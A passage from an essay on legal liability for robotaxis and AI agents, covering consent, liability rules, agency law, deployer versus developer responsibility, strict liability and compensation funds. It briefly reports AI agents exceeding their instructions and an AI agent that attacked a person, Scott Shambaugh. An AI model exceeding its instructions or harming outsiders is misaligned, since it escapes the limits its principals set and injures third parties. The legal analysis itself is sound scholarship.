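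The $5 average obscures this, and it also obscures how much harder learning is for some people. A person with dementia may not be able to learn four systems at all. A city that relies on public education would have to protect such people some other way, and the comparison should include that cost.

### Paying people instead of asking them

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes two ways the law can protect something a person is entitled to. Under a property rule, others must get the owner's consent and pay whatever price the owner will accept. Under a liability rule, they may take or damage it without asking, but must pay an amount that a court or official sets. The captain in the storm could use the dock under a liability rule.

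Coase's point about bargaining explains why streets need a liability rule, since a robotaxi company can't reach an agreement with everyone who might walk past its cars. Compensation lets the service run without leaving injured people to pay for it, but the officially set amount may be far less than the person would have accepted. A court might value two minutes stuck in the road at a few cents, but hardly any wheelchair user would accept that amount to let a robot block a kerb ramp.

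Email is different because the sender is already contacting the person and can respect a refusal. Offering the baker 50 cents for each unwanted sales message would reduce the number of messages, but it would still let the company buy her attention after she had said no. When a deployer can easily find out whether someone is willing to deal with its agent, it has little excuse for paying them instead of getting their consent.

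Defenders of robotaxis sometimes justify the risk to pedestrians by pointing to benefits instead of payment. If the cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, as Waymo's crash record suggests, then everyone on foot is safer with them and would have had good reason to agree to them in advance. This is a strong argument for letting the cars operate, but it is less convincing as a substitute for consent, because people can have good reason to agree to something without agreeing to it, which is why a surgeon has to ask even before a beneficial operation.

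Even if the public's imagined agreement counts, it would probably have included conditions. People choosing in advance would want the owners of these safer cars to compensate the injured and clear the way for fire engines, unless those conditions would keep the cars off the road altogether.

### Who answers for an AI agent

It is harder to know whom to ask for compensation when the harm comes from an online agent than from a robotaxi, because the agent may be acting for an unknown user through several companies' software. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that developers have focused on making an agent serve one person's goals and ignored the costs it imposes on outsiders. Any penalty has to fall on a person or a company because, as Kolt also points out, fines and prison don't deter agents, which by default don't value money or freedom.

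Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, find a similar gap in computer science, which has mostly studied the agent and its user. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, also protects the third party. It encourages an agent to reveal whom it represents, so the third party can decide whether to do business with that person and knows who is responsible if something goes wrong. Scott Shambaugh did not know whom the AI agent that attacked him represented.

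Courts have not always found it difficult to apply existing liability law to AI. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a fare, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024. Many scholars think AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing law, a view that Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, calls technological exceptionalism. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues, however, that deployers ought to expect agents to exceed their instructions, because people have published so many accounts of it.

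Dividing responsibility among the companies involved is harder. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no legal system yet divides it among the model's developer, the suppliers of the surrounding software, the deployer and any human reviewer. The blame can easily fall on the reviewer, who may have had little control. For example, Waymo's remote worker gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, but how much blame the worker deserves depends on what they could see.

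Third parties would be better off if they could claim from the deployer and leave it to recover the money from its suppliers. The deployer chose those suppliers and has contracts with them, while the third party may not know their names. The deployer also tends to hold the evidence. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing records are "not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the system that should have kept them. A court could reasonably presume against a company that kept no log of what its agent sent.

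The objection to making deployers pay first is that some of them also have little control over the agent. A baker who rents a sales agent, for example, can't inspect the model. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes Christina Lee's argument that developers act as "shadow principals" and that agency law does not account for their lasting but hidden influence over agents. Small deployers therefore need an enforceable right to recover from the developer. A contract that excludes this right would leave the baker paying for a fault she couldn't prevent.

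### Whether full liability would delay safer cars

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a robotaxi service makes a profit of $8 million a year before paying any compensation. Despite taking every reasonable precaution, it causes $10 million of harm to outsiders. It also prevents $30 million of injuries that human drivers would have caused, but nobody pays it for doing so. Under strict liability, which requires payment even without fault, the service loses $2 million a year and closes, leaving society $28 million a year worse off.

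This is Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that it makes a company pay for all the harm it does, although the company may receive only part of the benefit it creates. Lawsuits made vaccines so hard to manufacture in the United States that Congress set up a separate compensation scheme, which shows that the danger is real. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which companies pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under that rule, the service in the example would survive, and the people it injured would bear the $10 million themselves.

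Defenders of strict liability have an old reply, which Ramakrishnan quotes from an 1880 English judgment about a dangerous machine. An owner who profits from the machine should pay for the damage it does, and if the profits can't cover that, "the loss ought not to be borne by the community or the injured person". The economist Steven Shavell adds a practical reason in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*: someone who doesn't have to pay for harm does too much of the activity that causes it. For instance, a robotaxi company that owes nothing for accidents that happen despite its care has less reason to stop empty cars from driving around between passengers.

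Shavell proposes charging for all the harm and subsidising the unpaid benefits. In the example, a $5 million subsidy would turn the loss into a $3 million profit, and the injured would be compensated. Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could calculate such subsidies, even for cars, and thinks it close to hopeless for general-purpose AI models with thousands of uses. He is probably right about the models, but the calculation looks more manageable for robotaxis, because a regulator can compare their injuries per mile with those of human drivers.

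It also matters whether human drivers face the same rule. If only robotaxi companies had to pay for accidents that were nobody's fault, they could lose business to human-driven taxis that hurt more people. If human drivers had to pay too, the safer service would have a cost advantage.

A compensation fund could avoid much of this dispute. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that the vaccine compensation scheme delivers 85% of damages to victims. A similar fund for driverless vehicles, funded by a per-mile charge, would compensate pedestrians without a long argument about fault. Each company's charge would have to rise with its injury record, or careful companies would subsidize careless ones.

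Some charges are too small to threaten a company's survival. SB 1246's penalties may not apply when a crew quickly pushes a stalled car aside, but a fixed fee for each car moved would cover that work. At $1,000 per car, the four incidents that responders recorded during San Francisco's power cut would have cost Waymo $4,000, far too little to keep a safer car off the road.
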